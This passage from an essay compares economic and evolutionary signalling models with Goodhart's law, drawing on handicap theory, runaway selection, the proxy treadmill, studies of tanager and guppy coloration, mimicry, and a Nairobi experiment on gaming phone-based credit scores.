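### The assumption that makes the difference

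The bar at 0.7 works because the receiver knows what approval is worth to the agent. Suppose it is worth 0.09 to some agents and 0.16 to others, and the receiver can't tell which are which. Agents who value approval more will exaggerate by up to 0.4, so those with a true probability of 0.3 can reach the bar. Raising the bar to 0.8 would keep them out, but it would also exclude agents who value approval less and have true probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5, whose actions the receiver wants to approve. No single bar is right for both groups. Agents who value approval more have more gaming ability in Frankel and Kartik's sense, and when that ability varies and the receiver can't observe it, a report no longer reveals even whether an agent's true probability is above 0.4.

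In the models where a targeted signal loses information, senders differ in how much they raise the signal, for reasons that the receiver can't see and that don't simply follow from the quality the receiver wants to know. Most of the models without this loss lack such differences. If every student in the worked example had the same gaming ability, all scores would rise by the same amount, and the college could subtract it whatever weight it gave the test. If gaming ability rose exactly in line with natural action, preparation would spread the scores out without changing anyone's rank, and the college could correct for that too. In Spence's schooling example, the cost of a year of schooling depends only on ability, so an employer who knows how much schooling an applicant chose can work out the applicant's ability.

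Frankel and Kartik note that information can also disappear when a test has a maximum score, even if all students have the same gaming ability. If many students prepare well enough to reach the maximum, the college can't tell them apart. Strathern's 2.1 may be partly a case of this, because a scale with few grades leaves good students little room to stand out.

A receiver's old formula will stop fitting if everyone starts gaming the signal equally, which leaves the signal as informative as before, or if only some people do, which makes it less informative. To find out which has happened, a lender has to wait until loans fall due, fit the best new formula it can, and check whether the new formula predicts repayment less well than the old one did on the old data.

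## Evolutionary models of honest and inflating signals

In evolutionary models, selection determines the length of a peacock's tail, whereas job applicants choose how much schooling to get. Males with more successful tails leave more offspring, until no other tail would do better. Biologists have nevertheless had much the same argument as economists about what keeps a rewarded signal honest. They have also asked what happens when the cost of producing a signal evolves along with the signal, a possibility that Spence's model leaves out.

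### Zahavi's handicap and Grafen's model

Zahavi thought that displays are honest because they are wasteful. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2023) quote him in *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals*: "by wasting one proves conclusively that one has enough assets to waste". Critics found this un-Darwinian, since evolution normally favours traits despite their drawbacks, not because of them. Zahavi replied that signals evolve by a separate process, "signal selection", which favours waste. Most biologists accepted his idea only in 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model and concluded that a trait that signals quality "must be a handicap".

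Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) restate the model in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*. Males differ in quality, which females cannot see. A male's fitness depends on his signal, the quality females infer from it and his true quality. A female loses fitness if she overestimates or underestimates a male's quality. At equilibrium, no male could increase his fitness by changing his signal, and females could not reduce their average loss by interpreting signals differently.

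In Grafen's best-known example, a male's chance of survival is his quality, a number between 0 and 1, raised to the power of his signal. Suppose quality runs from 0.5 to 0.9, and a surviving male's mating success is proportional to the quality females attribute to him. Then

fitness = q^a × inferred quality

where q is true quality and a is the signal. A male's best signal is the one at which a further increase would cost him as much in survival, proportionally, as it would gain him in matings. If females infer quality correctly and the worst males don't signal, this works out as

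a = ln(ln 0.5 / ln q)

| Quality | Signal | Chance of survival | Fitness | Fitness if he copied a male of quality 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 79% | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 1.88 | 82% | 0.74 | – |

No male gains by bluffing, because the same signal is more dangerous for a poor male than for a good one. As in Spence's separating equilibrium, the signal reveals each male's quality exactly to females but is very wasteful, since the tail kills 18 per cent of the best males.

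### Whether honesty needs cost

Grafen's conclusion was too strong, because his result depended on the particular cost he assumed. An honest signal must bring no net benefit to those who fake it, but it need not be costly to those who send it honestly. *Honest signalling made simple*, by Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, describes signals that have almost no cost up to the honest level and a high cost beyond it. For example, a badge of fighting ability might take hardly any energy to grow but stay honest because rivals attack weak animals that wear one, and if no weak animal wears the badge, none suffers that penalty.

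*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that the fitness an animal loses by producing its honest signal at equilibrium has no effect on whether honesty is stable. The loss can be zero or even negative, meaning that the signal benefits the sender before anyone responds to it.

A simple case of their formula shows why. Suppose a chick begs for z units of food, each worth 2 to the chick, and the parent wants to give a chick exactly the n units it needs. Let begging affect the chick in other ways too, such as by using energy, so that

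fitness = 2z + D − 2(z − n) − (z − n)²

The first term is the value of the food, and the others are the side effects of begging. The expression simplifies to 2n + D − (z − n)², which is highest when z = n, so each chick does best to ask for what it needs. D is the side effect at the honest level, and it can be −1, 0 or 1 without changing what any chick should do.

However, begging that is "cost-free" in this sense still costs a chick something compared with silence. If D is 0, a chick that needs one unit incurs no cost when it asks for one, but if it had kept quiet, the side effects would have been worth 1 to it. Chisausky and colleagues make the related point that when costs rise smoothly, the equilibrium signal is always at least slightly stronger than the trait would be if no receiver responded to it. This excess can be tiny, and it can disappear if the cost has a sharp kink.

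The two groups agree about most of this mathematics but disagree about what to call it. Chisausky and colleagues defend the handicap *hypothesis*, that some signals stay honest because they are more costly for poor senders, while still being substantially costly for good ones. They reject the handicap *principle*, that all costly honest signals work this way. They credit this distinction to Penn and Számadó, but Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call Zahavi's hypothesis itself erroneous, and Számadó and colleagues reject both the hypothesis and the principle. They read Grafen's model as an ordinary trade-off between surviving and reproducing, in which a male who gives up some survival for more matings has made an investment rather than a waste.

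In the example, 18 per cent of males die whether this is called a cost or an investment. The disagreement about evidence is more substantive. Számadó and colleagues say that decades of research have found no support for the handicap principle's predictions, and that many studies found signals that were both honest and costly without showing that the cost caused the honesty. Chisausky and colleagues think it is still an open empirical question how often real signals depend on costs that honest senders bear.

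They also disagree about efficiency. Számadó and colleagues say that at an honest equilibrium, high-quality senders get a better "exchange rate", meaning more fitness for the same investment. Chisausky and colleagues give a counterexample in which begging requires more investment from hungry chicks than from well-fed ones. With their formulas, a well-fed chick does best to beg at a strength of about 2.6, and gains nearly four times what it invests. A hungry chick does best at about 5.7, and gains only 1.1 times what it invests. The parent can still tell them apart because their best signals differ. Számadó and colleagues' rule is reliable only under further assumptions, such as that no signal requires more investment from a better sender than from a worse one.

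The agreement matters more than the dispute for the comparison with Goodhart's law. Honest signals can take almost no resources to produce, so waste cannot be what makes signalling a form of proxy failure. The shared account also predicts when signals fail. Számadó and colleagues expect dishonesty when senders of different quality face the same trade-off, as when an edible butterfly can grow a poisonous butterfly's wing pattern as easily as the poisonous one can.

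### Index signals and exaggerated cues

Some signals seem impossible to fake. A spider can show a rival how heavy it is by shaking the web, and a light spider can't shake it as hard as a heavy one. Biologists call this an *index signal*. Spence similarly used "indices" for features an applicant can't alter, though a spider decides whether to shake the web.

An index that cannot be faked meets one of John and colleagues' conditions for avoiding proxy failure, because the proxy can't be raised without also advancing the goal. Chisausky and colleagues doubt that many indices are impossible to fake. A red deer stag with a longer neck has a deeper roar, and a longer neck usually goes with a bigger body and greater fighting ability. But a stag could evolve a longer neck without becoming a better fighter. He probably doesn't because such a neck would harm him in other ways, which makes the roar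 harmful, rather than impossible, to fake. An unfakeable signal has to display the very quality the receiver cares about. An intricate dance shows that a bird is agile, but not that it is good at finding food, since it may have become agile by sacrificing eyesight.

Biernaskie and colleagues explain why some signals become extravagant and others don't. They begin with a cue that already increases with quality. Perhaps stronger birds fly best with slightly longer tails. Let β be the increase in the best tail length for flight with each unit of quality. Females begin to prefer longer tails, and males then gain by growing tails longer than is best for flight. With the other parameters set to 1, the exaggeration approaches 1/β for males far above the minimum quality. Their fitness formula gives these losses:

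| Slope of the original cue (β) | Exaggeration of the tail | Fitness lost by having a tail worse for flight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 86% |

Good males hardly have to exaggerate when the slope is steep, because a poor male would need a tail far from his own best length to pass for a good one. If the slope is shallow, a poor male can pass with a tail close to his own best length, so good males have to exaggerate greatly to stand out.

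In every row, females can infer quality exactly from tail length. A female who still used the relationship from before males exaggerated their tails would overestimate the quality of nearly every male, but she could correct this by learning the new relationship. In Spence's model the reward creates information, but here tail length was already a perfect guide to quality before females rewarded it, so the reward neither adds nor removes information and only makes males worse at flying.

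### Runaway selection

Long tails can also evolve without indicating that their owners are any healthier. Ronald Fisher suggested that females first preferred certain traits because those traits were associated with quality. If peahens that favour slightly longer tails have healthier chicks, the preference spreads. Long-tailed males then gain matings from the preference itself, as well as from whatever made them healthy. Their chicks tend to inherit both the long tail and their mothers' preference for it, so the two spread together. This process, called *runaway selection*, can lengthen tails well beyond what is good for survival.

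Females began to choose mates by tail length because it indicated health, and their choosing by it ended that connection. This is very close to Strathern's version of Goodhart's law. John and colleagues say that biologists who expect ornaments to indicate fitness have to regard runaway selection as proxy failure. The biologist Richard Prum, following Darwin, argues that animals can instead evolve a taste for beauty that indicates nothing else.

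Chisausky and colleagues exclude runaway traits from their theory of signalling, on the ground that these traits reveal no hidden quality of interest to the receiver. That is reasonable in a paper about honesty, but counting only informative traits as signals makes it true by definition that a signal can't lose all its information, just as John and colleagues' glossary makes every signal a proxy by definition. A comparison of signalling with proxy failure should include a tail that once indicated health but no longer does, even if this definition no longer counts it as a signal.

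### The proxy treadmill

In *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice* (2020), McCoy and Haig introduced the term "proxy treadmill" for a process that needs no genetic link between trait and preference. They imagine female birds that judge males by how red their feathers are, because only healthy males can make enough pigment. Some males then evolve a feather structure that makes the same pigment look 25 per cent redder. If females accept males with a redness of 100 or more, a male whose pigment would have produced a redness of only 80 now passes. Females can respond by raising the standard to 125. Once all males have the new structure, the same males pass as before.

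Females therefore lose information only while the trick is spreading, as the lender does when some borrowers game their scores and others don't. Females can also add a second test, such as a vigorous dance, and males then have to both be red and dance well.

McCoy and Haig expect this contest to have three effects. *Instability* means the signal never stops changing, because males keep finding new ways to look better than they are. *Escalation* means more of the same signal, such as redder feathers. *Elaboration* means new features or whole new signals in addition to the old ones.

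McCoy and Haig explain why one female can't abandon a test on her own, even after it has stopped working. If she mates with a dull male and the other females still like red, her sons will be dull and few females will want them. The old preference therefore survives as what McCoy and Haig call *aesthetic residue*. Princeton University had a similar problem when it tried to stop grade inflation in 2004. Other universities did not follow, critics said that low grades would harm Princeton's students in the job market, and the university gave up in 2014.

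McCoy and Haig conclude that honest signalling "is not an equilibrium state", but their argument supports a weaker claim. Redder feathers and extra dances would also appear if females kept the signals informative by raising their standards, as Spence's employers do when schooling becomes cheaper for less able applicants. Honesty breaks down for long only if tricks arrive faster than females can respond, and only if they help low-quality males more than high-quality ones. McCoy and Haig think low-quality males do have the stronger incentive to exaggerate, which is plausible. But they admit that it is hard to reconstruct a mating display's history well enough to observe a treadmill in operation, and they turn to hormones in pregnancy for a clearer case.

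John and colleagues suggest that equilibrium models may hide such processes, because they describe where a contest would end if conditions never changed. This is a fair criticism of Grafen's model, in which the cost of a signal is fixed. Deciding between the two views requires knowing how fast the contest approaches equilibrium and how fast conditions change.

### Harris's three rates

Keith Harris, one of the commentators to whom Braganza and colleagues reply, addresses exactly this. He noticed that the treadmill contradicts the models in which costly signals persist indefinitely, and that the two sides make different assumptions about cost. He describes a signalling system by three quantities:

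- p, how strongly receivers prefer the signal
- s, how much senders invest in it
- m, its marginal cost, such as the survival a peacock loses for a slightly longer tail

Most evolutionary models let p and s change but treat m as a fixed property of the signal. Harris says that under Goodhart's law, senders can optimise a proxy either by putting more resources into it or by making it easier to produce. The same pressure that raises s can therefore lower m. Zahavi had suggested that signals might become easier to produce, inflate and be replaced by others, but according to Harris nobody had modelled this process.

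Harris writes Δp, Δs and Δm for the rates at which receivers' preference, investment in the signal and marginal cost change. Preference raises investment, and marginal cost limits it. Receivers strengthen or weaken their preference according to how much they gain from attending to the signal, and they may settle on a preference for a signal that is only partly reliable. The outcome depends on two ratios. Δp/Δs compares how fast receivers adjust with how fast the signal inflates, and Δm/Δs shows how quickly the restraint imposed by cost weakens.

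| Region | Rates | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | Preference changes much faster than investment, and investment much faster than cost | Costly signals can be stable, and receivers can ignore inflated ones |
| B | Cost falls faster than investment can rise | Even costly signals inflate, unless investment can rise only slowly |
| C | Preference changes slowly compared with investment | Inflated signals persist |

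Region A contains the handicap models. In these models, tails lengthen only until the burden of further growth outweighs the benefit, and females lose interest in a display that is easy to produce if it becomes too exaggerated. Harris adds that a treadmill can occur even in this region if receivers misperceive signals.

In region B, the region of the proxy treadmill, cost stops restraining the signal. Suppose a peacock's best tail length is p/m, where m is the marginal cost of length. If m falls by 10 per cent in each generation, the best length nearly triples in ten generations. But if tails can lengthen by at most 1 per cent in each generation, they will be only about 10 per cent longer by then. Their length now depends on how fast tails can change, and hardly at all on what they cost. Harris therefore expects the only stable signals in this region to be those that senders can't easily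 increase.

Region C has a slower treadmill, because receivers are slow to abandon an inflated signal and adopt another. McCoy and Haig's aesthetic residue would fit here. Females have a low Δp if dropping an old preference would be too harmful, whatever they might gain from better information.

Under the same toy rule, whether region A looks stable depends on the number of generations considered. If m falls by only 0.1 per cent per generation, tails are 1 per cent longer after ten generations, which looks stable, but 2.7 times as long after a thousand. A handicap model may therefore describe a species well over a century but badly over an epoch.

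Harris also distinguishes two explanations of index signals. An index may be reliable because its marginal cost is high and stays high, in which case it is a costly signal. Or senders may be unable to manipulate its level, so Δs is close to zero. To show that the second explanation is right, a biologist would have to find what limits the signal and show that this limit has nothing to do with the cost of production. By this test, the spider's shaking web is a good candidate for the second explanation, and the stag's roar is a doubtful one.

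This is the most direct connection yet between the two theories. It treats a stable signal and a treadmill as outcomes of one process at different speeds, and it identifies the assumption that separates them. It is only a sketch, and Harris says no one has yet developed a full model with a falling marginal cost.

Harris uses a single marginal cost for all senders, but in Spence's model a fall in the cost of a signal does harm only if the cost falls for less able senders in particular. The scheme therefore predicts inflation in region B, which is not the same as proxy failure. John and colleagues accept that costly signals may remain informative while they inflate. A better version would use separate marginal costs for more and less able senders and track the difference between them.

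### What a peahen wants

All these accounts assume that we can identify a peahen's goal. Peter Nonacs, another commentator, thinks John and colleagues have chosen the wrong one. They treat runaway selection as a failure because the peahen has less healthy sons. Nonacs argues that selection favours peahens that have more grandchildren than others, and that a long tail is an accurate proxy for that.

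Suppose a plain son has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and would then attract one mate, while a long-tailed son has a 50 per cent chance and would attract four. On average, the plain son gets 0.8 mates and the long-tailed son gets 2. A peahen that chose a healthy, plain father would have healthier sons but fewer grandchildren. Nonacs also reverses the usual explanation of runaway selection, in which the tail is a stable proxy because trait and preference became genetically linked. In his view, they became linked because the tail accurately predicted which mate would give a peahen more grandchildren.

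Nonacs makes a similar objection to an example about marsupials. Some mothers give birth to more young than they have teats, and the newborns race to claim one. John and colleagues think speed is the mother's proxy for quality, and that newborns have corrupted it by growing strong forearms at the expense of the rest of their bodies. Nonacs replies that a newborn gains nothing by winning a teat and then dying before it can breed. Selection should therefore produce the best compromise between strong forearms and survival, which is what the mother needs too.

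This second objection is weaker. John and colleagues cite an observation of 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. Suppose a normal newborn has an 80 per cent chance of growing up if it gets a teat, and so a 58 per cent chance overall. A newborn with stronger arms might be certain to get a teat but have only a 75 per cent chance of growing up. Strong arms would then spread, even if we count half the harm to its siblings, who share half its genes. Once all the newborns have them, each has a 54 per cent chance, and the mother raises 9.75 young on average instead of 10.4. Selection favours leaving more descendants in both mother and newborn, but the newborn gains by taking a sibling's place, while the mother gains nothing from the swap.

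Braganza and colleagues call the objection about peahens "completely valid" and do not defend healthy sons as the true goal. They say there is no correct goal, only different levels at which to describe a system. But they think it is still useful to ask whether a proxy reflects some underlying value or has become valuable only because everyone uses it. They imagine peafowl on a neighbouring island where a predator catches every male with an unusually long tail. Runaway selection never starts there, so the birds waste less energy and their average fitness is higher. In the example above, long tails win mates only at the expense of other males, so if every male had one, the population would have more deaths and no additional matings. Braganza and colleagues admit that biologists rightly dispute whether "the good of the population" can be a goal.

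Nonacs is right that the tail serves the peahen that chooses it. But if her goal is defined as whatever selection favours, a preference that spread because it was favoured will nearly always look successful, which makes proxy failure at equilibrium almost impossible. Defining her goal as having healthy sons creates the opposite problem, because it holds her to a purpose that the tail may have served long ago and that she never had. Evolution has no goal set in advance against which to judge her preference, whereas the French officials in Hanoi already wanted fewer rats when they offered a bounty for tails.

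A biologist can still decide, before looking at the data, whether the quantity of interest is how long a male's sons live or how many mates they attract. After runaway selection, a father's tail length may predict his sons' number of mates but not their lifespan.

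## Observations of signals in animals and plants

To show that a signal in nature has failed as a proxy, a biologist has to measure both the signal and the quality it is supposed to indicate, and find that the link between them has weakened. Several of the best-known examples come from studies that measured only the signal.

### Red feathers in tanagers

Birds can't make carotenoids, the pigments in many red, orange and yellow feathers, and have to get them from food. Biologists have therefore often treated a male's red feathers as an honest signal of his health. In *Microstructures amplify carotenoid plumage signals in tanagers*, McCoy, Shultz and colleagues (2021) asked how much of the colour comes from the pigment. They studied museum specimens of one male and one female from each of ten kinds of *Ramphocelus* tanager, songbirds whose males have vivid patches and whose females are duller.

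The males' colours were more saturated, meaning purer. But when the researchers extracted the pigments, they found much the same carotenoids in both sexes, and using statistical models they estimated the females' level at 95 per cent of the males'. Under an electron microscope, they saw that the sexes differed in feather structure. A feather's shaft carries barbs, and each barb carries smaller barbules. Most females had simple barbs with flat barbules. The males' barbs were wider in 80 per cent of the species, and their barbules stuck up at an angle.

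The researchers then simulated light striking an average barb of each sex, 22 by 19 micrometres for females and 40 by 28 for males. At the centre of the barb, 788 watts per square metre passed through the male shape, 74 per cent more than the 452 that passed through the female shape. More light passing through the same pigment should give a purer colour. The simulation left out the pigment, so it did not measure any gain in redness, but males with wider, more oblong barbs had more saturated feathers. In another simulation, tilting the barbules from flat to 80 degrees cut the light they reflected from about 4 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This makes black feathers blacker and makes the colours next to them look brighter by contrast.

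Feather structure doesn't explain the whole difference between the sexes, because many females also have a dark pigment, melanin, in their coloured feathers. When the researchers subtracted the melanin from a female's measured colour and added the predicted effect of a thicker barb, the result closely matched the male's colour in two species but not in a third.

McCoy and colleagues interpret the male feathers as gaming, because a male with thicker barbs can look redder without eating and processing more carotenoids. They suggest that selection for redness by any means may have "gradually diluted the information about male quality", and that the proxy treadmill produced the variety of male feather structures.

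McCoy and colleagues inferred this loss of information rather than measuring it. A female compares males of her own species, but the study had only one male from most species, and no data on any male's health or on which males the females chose. The structures might even be informative, if males in poor condition can't grow them. McCoy and colleagues call their study exploratory and say that further work is needed to find out which structures, if any, are linked to quality. John and colleagues, who include McCoy, are less cautious when they cite the tanagers as evidence that males can game the system, "driving proxy failure". The tanager study found structures that make males look redder without more pigment, but it did not show that any female had chosen a worse mate as a result.

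Males and females had similar pigment levels, which raises a different doubt about honest signalling. If males carry carotenoids as a costly signal to the females choosing among them, it is odd that females carry nearly as much. But the method recorded the strength of each pigment's reading, not its amount, and males may also be choosing colourful females.

Greater flamingos are a weaker example of gaming. They spread a coloured oil over their feathers, more often when they are displaying, which makes them look pinker than their feathers alone would. But the oil's colour also comes from carotenoids, so a bird that is short of them may have less to spread.

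### Pigments that guppies make for themselves

Male guppies court females by displaying orange spots. The spots contain yellow carotenoids, which come mainly from algae, and red pigments called drosopterins, which the fish make themselves. John and colleagues cite drosopterins as a potentially less demanding way to produce the colour that females like.

Grether, Hudon and Endler (2001) found in *Carotenoid scarcity, synthetic pteridine pigments and the evolution of sexual coloration* that male guppies used more drosopterin in streams where carotenoids were plentiful. If males used drosopterins to hide a shortage of carotenoids, they should make the most where carotenoids are scarcest. Grether says in *They call it 'guppy love'* (2011) that he had expected the fish to substitute drosopterins for carotenoids, but they were "matching carotenoid levels with drosopterins".

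The matching seems to keep the spots a particular shade of orange. In *Countergradient variation in the sexual coloration of guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, Grether, Cummings and Hudon (2005) compared wild guppies from six streams in Trinidad with descendants they raised in the laboratory on three levels of carotenoids. The differences in drosopterin between streams were largely genetic, and they kept the shade similar across streams despite differences in diet.

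Female choice could explain this. Deere, Grether and colleagues (2011), in *Female mate preference explains countergradient variation in the sexual coloration of guppies*, crossed a population that makes little drosopterin with one that makes a lot. They raised the second generation on a single diet to hold carotenoids constant, then let females choose among the males in 97 trials. Females preferred males with an intermediate amount of drosopterin, so a male who makes more of his own pigment than that becomes less attractive. In earlier experiments, females had preferred males raised on the most carotenoids, whether the males came from a high-drosopterin or low-drosopterin population.

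Matching makes it harder to tell which stream has more algae from the shade of the males' spots. But a female guppy chooses among males in her own stream, and a male there that has eaten more algae can still have more saturated spots. The 2001 study concluded that drosopterin "dilutes, but does not eliminate" what the carotenoids indicate.

Other research supports the second half of that conclusion. According to *Genetic basis of orange spot formation in the guppy (Poecilia reticulata)*, the saturation of the spots depends on carotenoid intake and on parasites, and males with larger spots tend to have offspring that avoid capture better. *Condition-dependent expression of pre- and postcopulatory sexual traits in guppies* cites two studies in which males with more orange were more successful when their sperm competed with another male's. The orange spots are therefore at most a partial proxy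 failure. Even the dilution is only inferred from the mixture of pigments, since nobody compared these males with guppies that make no drosopterin.

Substitution does seem to occur in agamid lizards. *Pteridine pigments compensate for environmental availability of carotenoids* reports that lizards in less productive habitats have less carotenoid in their skin and more pteridines, the family of pigments that includes drosopterins. But the amounts of pigment were unrelated to measures of sexual selection. If the lizards substituted pteridines to impress choosy mates, one would expect more pteridines in species where competition for mates is stronger.

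### Tests that embryos and newborns have to pass

McCoy and Haig thought pregnancy was a clearer example of the treadmill than courtship. To sustain an early pregnancy, the mother's ovary has to keep making progesterone, and luteinizing hormone from her pituitary gland stimulates it to do so. In primates and horses, embryos make chorionic gonadotropin, a hormone that mimics luteinizing hormone. On their account, mothers' bodies had been using luteinizing hormone to test whether an embryo was viable, and embryos that could supply a substitute were more likely to survive.

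Repeated rounds of this contest seem to have raised the amounts of hormone involved. John and colleagues report that embryos now produce "heroic" quantities and that mothers require them. Mutations have also changed the hormone's structure so that it stays in the mother's blood longer, which raises its concentration further.

This is good evidence of escalation, because the changes have left traces in the animals' genes, but it is much weaker evidence that the signal has lost information. If mothers require more hormone as embryos produce more, the test may distinguish strong embryos from weak ones as well as before, just as employers in Spence's model can ask for more schooling when it gets cheaper. Doctors still measure chorionic gonadotropin in early pregnancy, because an unusually slow rise can mean that the pregnancy is failing. Part of that link may exist only because too little hormone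 can itself end a pregnancy. Nobody can now measure how well smaller amounts predicted survival in the ancestors of today's primates.

The evidence from marsupials is weaker still. Newborn opossums have been observed competing for too few teats, but this does not show that the winners were less healthy than the losers. John and colleagues infer from the strength of newborns' forearms that newborns put too much into them. But a newborn marsupial needs strong forearms just to crawl to the teat. Newborn kangaroos have them too, even though they do not have to race for a teat, since a kangaroo usually has one baby at a time and four teats.

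Nonacs, who doubts that this is a proxy failure, also points out that every mother was once a newborn herself. A female who wins a teat thanks to strong arms may pass them on to her young, and if strong arms come with poor health, she will lose some of those young. This reduces the trait's benefit, but the trait could still spread. Once nearly every newborn has strong arms, a female born with weaker arms and a healthier body would probably lose the race and never become a mother, so she could not benefit from having healthier young.

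In their reply, John and colleagues speculate that the forearms may have permanently restricted marsupial evolution, since there are no marsupial whales or bats. Even if that is right, it is a disadvantage to the whole group over millions of years and does not show whether the fastest newborn in a litter is also the healthiest.

Plants also select among their embryos. The shrub *Caesalpinia pulcherrima* grows pods with between one and ten seeds and aborts pods with few. Some of these pods survive anyway, which John and colleagues count as proxy failure. They also include *Syzygium cuminii*, a tree whose embryos release substances that cause it to abort their neighbours. This is closer to sabotage than to a false signal. An embryo that can get rid of its rivals may well be the healthiest, although the tree might have done better to keep several.

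### Warning colours and their mimics

It is easier to tell whether a warning colour is a false signal, because a biologist can test whether the animal is poisonous. Many poisonous animals have bright, contrasting patterns. Predators that recognise these patterns avoid eating poison, and the prey avoid being attacked. Harmless species also benefit if predators avoid them, and many have evolved the same patterns. Predators' responses to the patterns have therefore made them a less accurate guide to poison, which is proxy failure as John and colleagues define it.

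Yet predators rarely stop avoiding the pattern. Nonacs explains this by the cost of mistakes. Suppose a harmless animal is worth 1 to a predator as a meal, and attacking a poisonous one costs 20. If a share *p* of the animals with the pattern are poisonous, attacking pays only when

1 − *p* > 20*p*, so *p* < 1/21

The predator should avoid all these prey even if 95 per cent are harmless. A starving predator, for which a meal is worth 10, should attack if fewer than a third are poisonous.

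So a signal's survival is not evidence that it has stayed accurate. A well-fed predator in this example avoids animals with the pattern whether all of them are poisonous or only one in ten. The pattern has lost much of its information in the second case, but ignoring it would still be a mistake.

John and colleagues hesitate to treat mimicry as a standard case of proxy failure. In their reply, they distinguish "closed" failure, in which rewarding a proxy makes it worse, from "open" failure, in which the proxy is poor for some outside reason. They discuss mimicry as open failure, with an outsider exploiting an existing signal. This seems wrong, since harmless prey gain from a warning pattern only because predators reward it by sparing animals that have it.

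It is also hard to reconcile with their original article, which describes a similar process in weeds as a proxy diverging from its goal. When farmers pull up whatever doesn't look like the crop, the surviving weeds come to resemble it. The crop's appearance is only a cue, because the crop did not evolve it to inform farmers. But if a farmer loses more by pulling up a crop plant than by leaving a weed, sparing many weeds can make sense, just as the predator spares many harmless animals.

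The harm done by mistakes can also prevent a signal from evolving at all. Nonacs asks why chicks don't carry a mark that shows a male bird which of them are his. Suppose one chick in ten has a different father, and half of all chicks survive when there is no mark. With a mark, the male feeds his own chicks better and 54 per cent of them survive, but he kills the others. Average survival falls to 48.6 per cent, so chicks do better on average without the mark. The male therefore has to rely on something less certain, such as having mated with the mother, even though no signal has deteriorated.

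### Signalling through several channels

Animals often combine signals, as when a spider's courtship dance includes both movements and vibrations. Hex, Isbilen and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodality as a safeguard of honesty in communication and language*, argue that combining signals, along with social controls, helps keep communication honest when the cost of producing a signal isn't enough to do so. They give three reasons. If conditions make one channel unreliable, the receiver still has another. The channels form a whole, so the receiver can check them against each other. A more complex signal is also harder to fake.

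Suppose half the males are healthy, and that a healthy male passes a test of colour nine times in ten while an unhealthy one passes one time in five. About 82 per cent of the males that pass are healthy. If females add a dance test with the same pass rates, and the results of the two tests are independent among males of the same health, 95 per cent of those that pass both are healthy. However, females now reject 19 per cent of healthy males instead of 10 per cent. If one trick gets an unhealthy male through both tests, the second test does not help females reject him.

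The receiver must also be able to combine the channels. The University of Marburg's *Commentary on Hex et al. (2026)* (2026) announces a response by Hoffmeister, Hintz and Scharinger, who think the argument works only if receivers have "rich" mental representations. Hex and colleagues accept that the need to belong may override honesty in highly cooperative societies.

McCoy and Haig interpret multiple ornaments differently, as tests that females added when the old ones stopped working. Both accounts could be true of the same bird. Females might start to watch a male's dance because his colour had become unreliable, and colour and dance together might then be more informative than colour alone ever was. A biologist therefore can't tell from the number of ornaments how well informed females are.

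### When a cheaper signal still informs

The evidence on the tanagers and the pregnancy hormone has a similar gap. In each case, researchers found that senders had a new method of producing a signal, and inferred that the signal had become less informative. Whether it has become less informative depends on which senders use the new method. Suppose three male birds have enough pigment for a redness of 10, 8 and 6, and that a thicker barb makes any feather look 50 per cent redder.

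| Who has thicker barbs | Most pigment | Middle | Least pigment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Every male | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Only the male with least pigment | 10 | 8 | 9 |

If every male has thicker barbs, females can still rank them correctly, and the differences between males are larger than before, which may make them easier to see. Females make a mistake only in the last row, where the male with the least pigment looks redder than the middle one. Measuring one male from each species isn't enough to tell which row describes tanagers.

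Biologists can investigate this by comparing many males of one species. *Dietary carotenoids predict plumage coloration in wild house finches* describes a study that sampled the gut contents of finches growing new feathers and found that males whose food contained more carotenoids grew brighter plumage. A similar study of tanagers could record each male's diet, health, colour and barb shape. If healthier males also grow thicker barbs, the barbs might make colour a better guide to health. But if colour were a poor guide, researchers would still need to compare these males with similar birds that have thin barbs, because colour might have been just as poor a guide before thick barbs evolved.

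## Field data and experiments on people

Researchers who study people can sometimes measure what the tanager researchers had to infer. They can record both a signal and the quality it is supposed to indicate, and see how the link between them changes once the signal brings a reward or becomes easier to produce.

### Phone use in Nairobi

Some lenders in Kenya decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits. Björkegren and colleagues built an app that imitates the lenders' apps and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as their income. The researchers had surveyed the participants, so they could check the predictions.

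In some weeks the app rewarded no particular behaviour, which showed how people normally used their phones. In others it paid for a single behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text sent, which showed how easily people could change it. Participants changed their texting more easily than their calling, and outgoing messages and calls more easily than incoming ones. They also differed in gaming ability, and someone at the 90th percentile found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th. Hidden differences of this kind destroy information in Frankel and Kartik's model.

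In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use made them look like, for example, high earners. High earners normally made more calls and sent fewer texts, so a standard rule, fitted to the normal weeks, added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text. A second rule allowed for the manipulation the researchers expected. It subtracted only 0.11 cents for each outgoing text, because people can easily send fewer texts. Some participants knew only what the app was predicting, while others also saw the formula and could calculate how much each call would earn them.

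The table gives the typical error in the payments, averaged over rules for income, intelligence and phone activity. The average payment was about $3.

| | Standard rule | Rule that anticipates manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal weeks, no reward | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Reward, formula hidden | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Reward, formula shown | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Showing people the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23 per cent. With the formula visible, the rule that anticipated manipulation had an error 13 per cent lower than the standard rule's. To write such a rule, a receiver has to know how costly each behaviour is to change, but may not need an experiment to find out. When the researchers asked 177 experts to guess, the costs implied by their answers were too low but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs.

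The groups in the last stage were small, and each figure in the bottom two rows is based on only 216 to 252 weekly observations. Even before anyone had a reason to game it, phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income.

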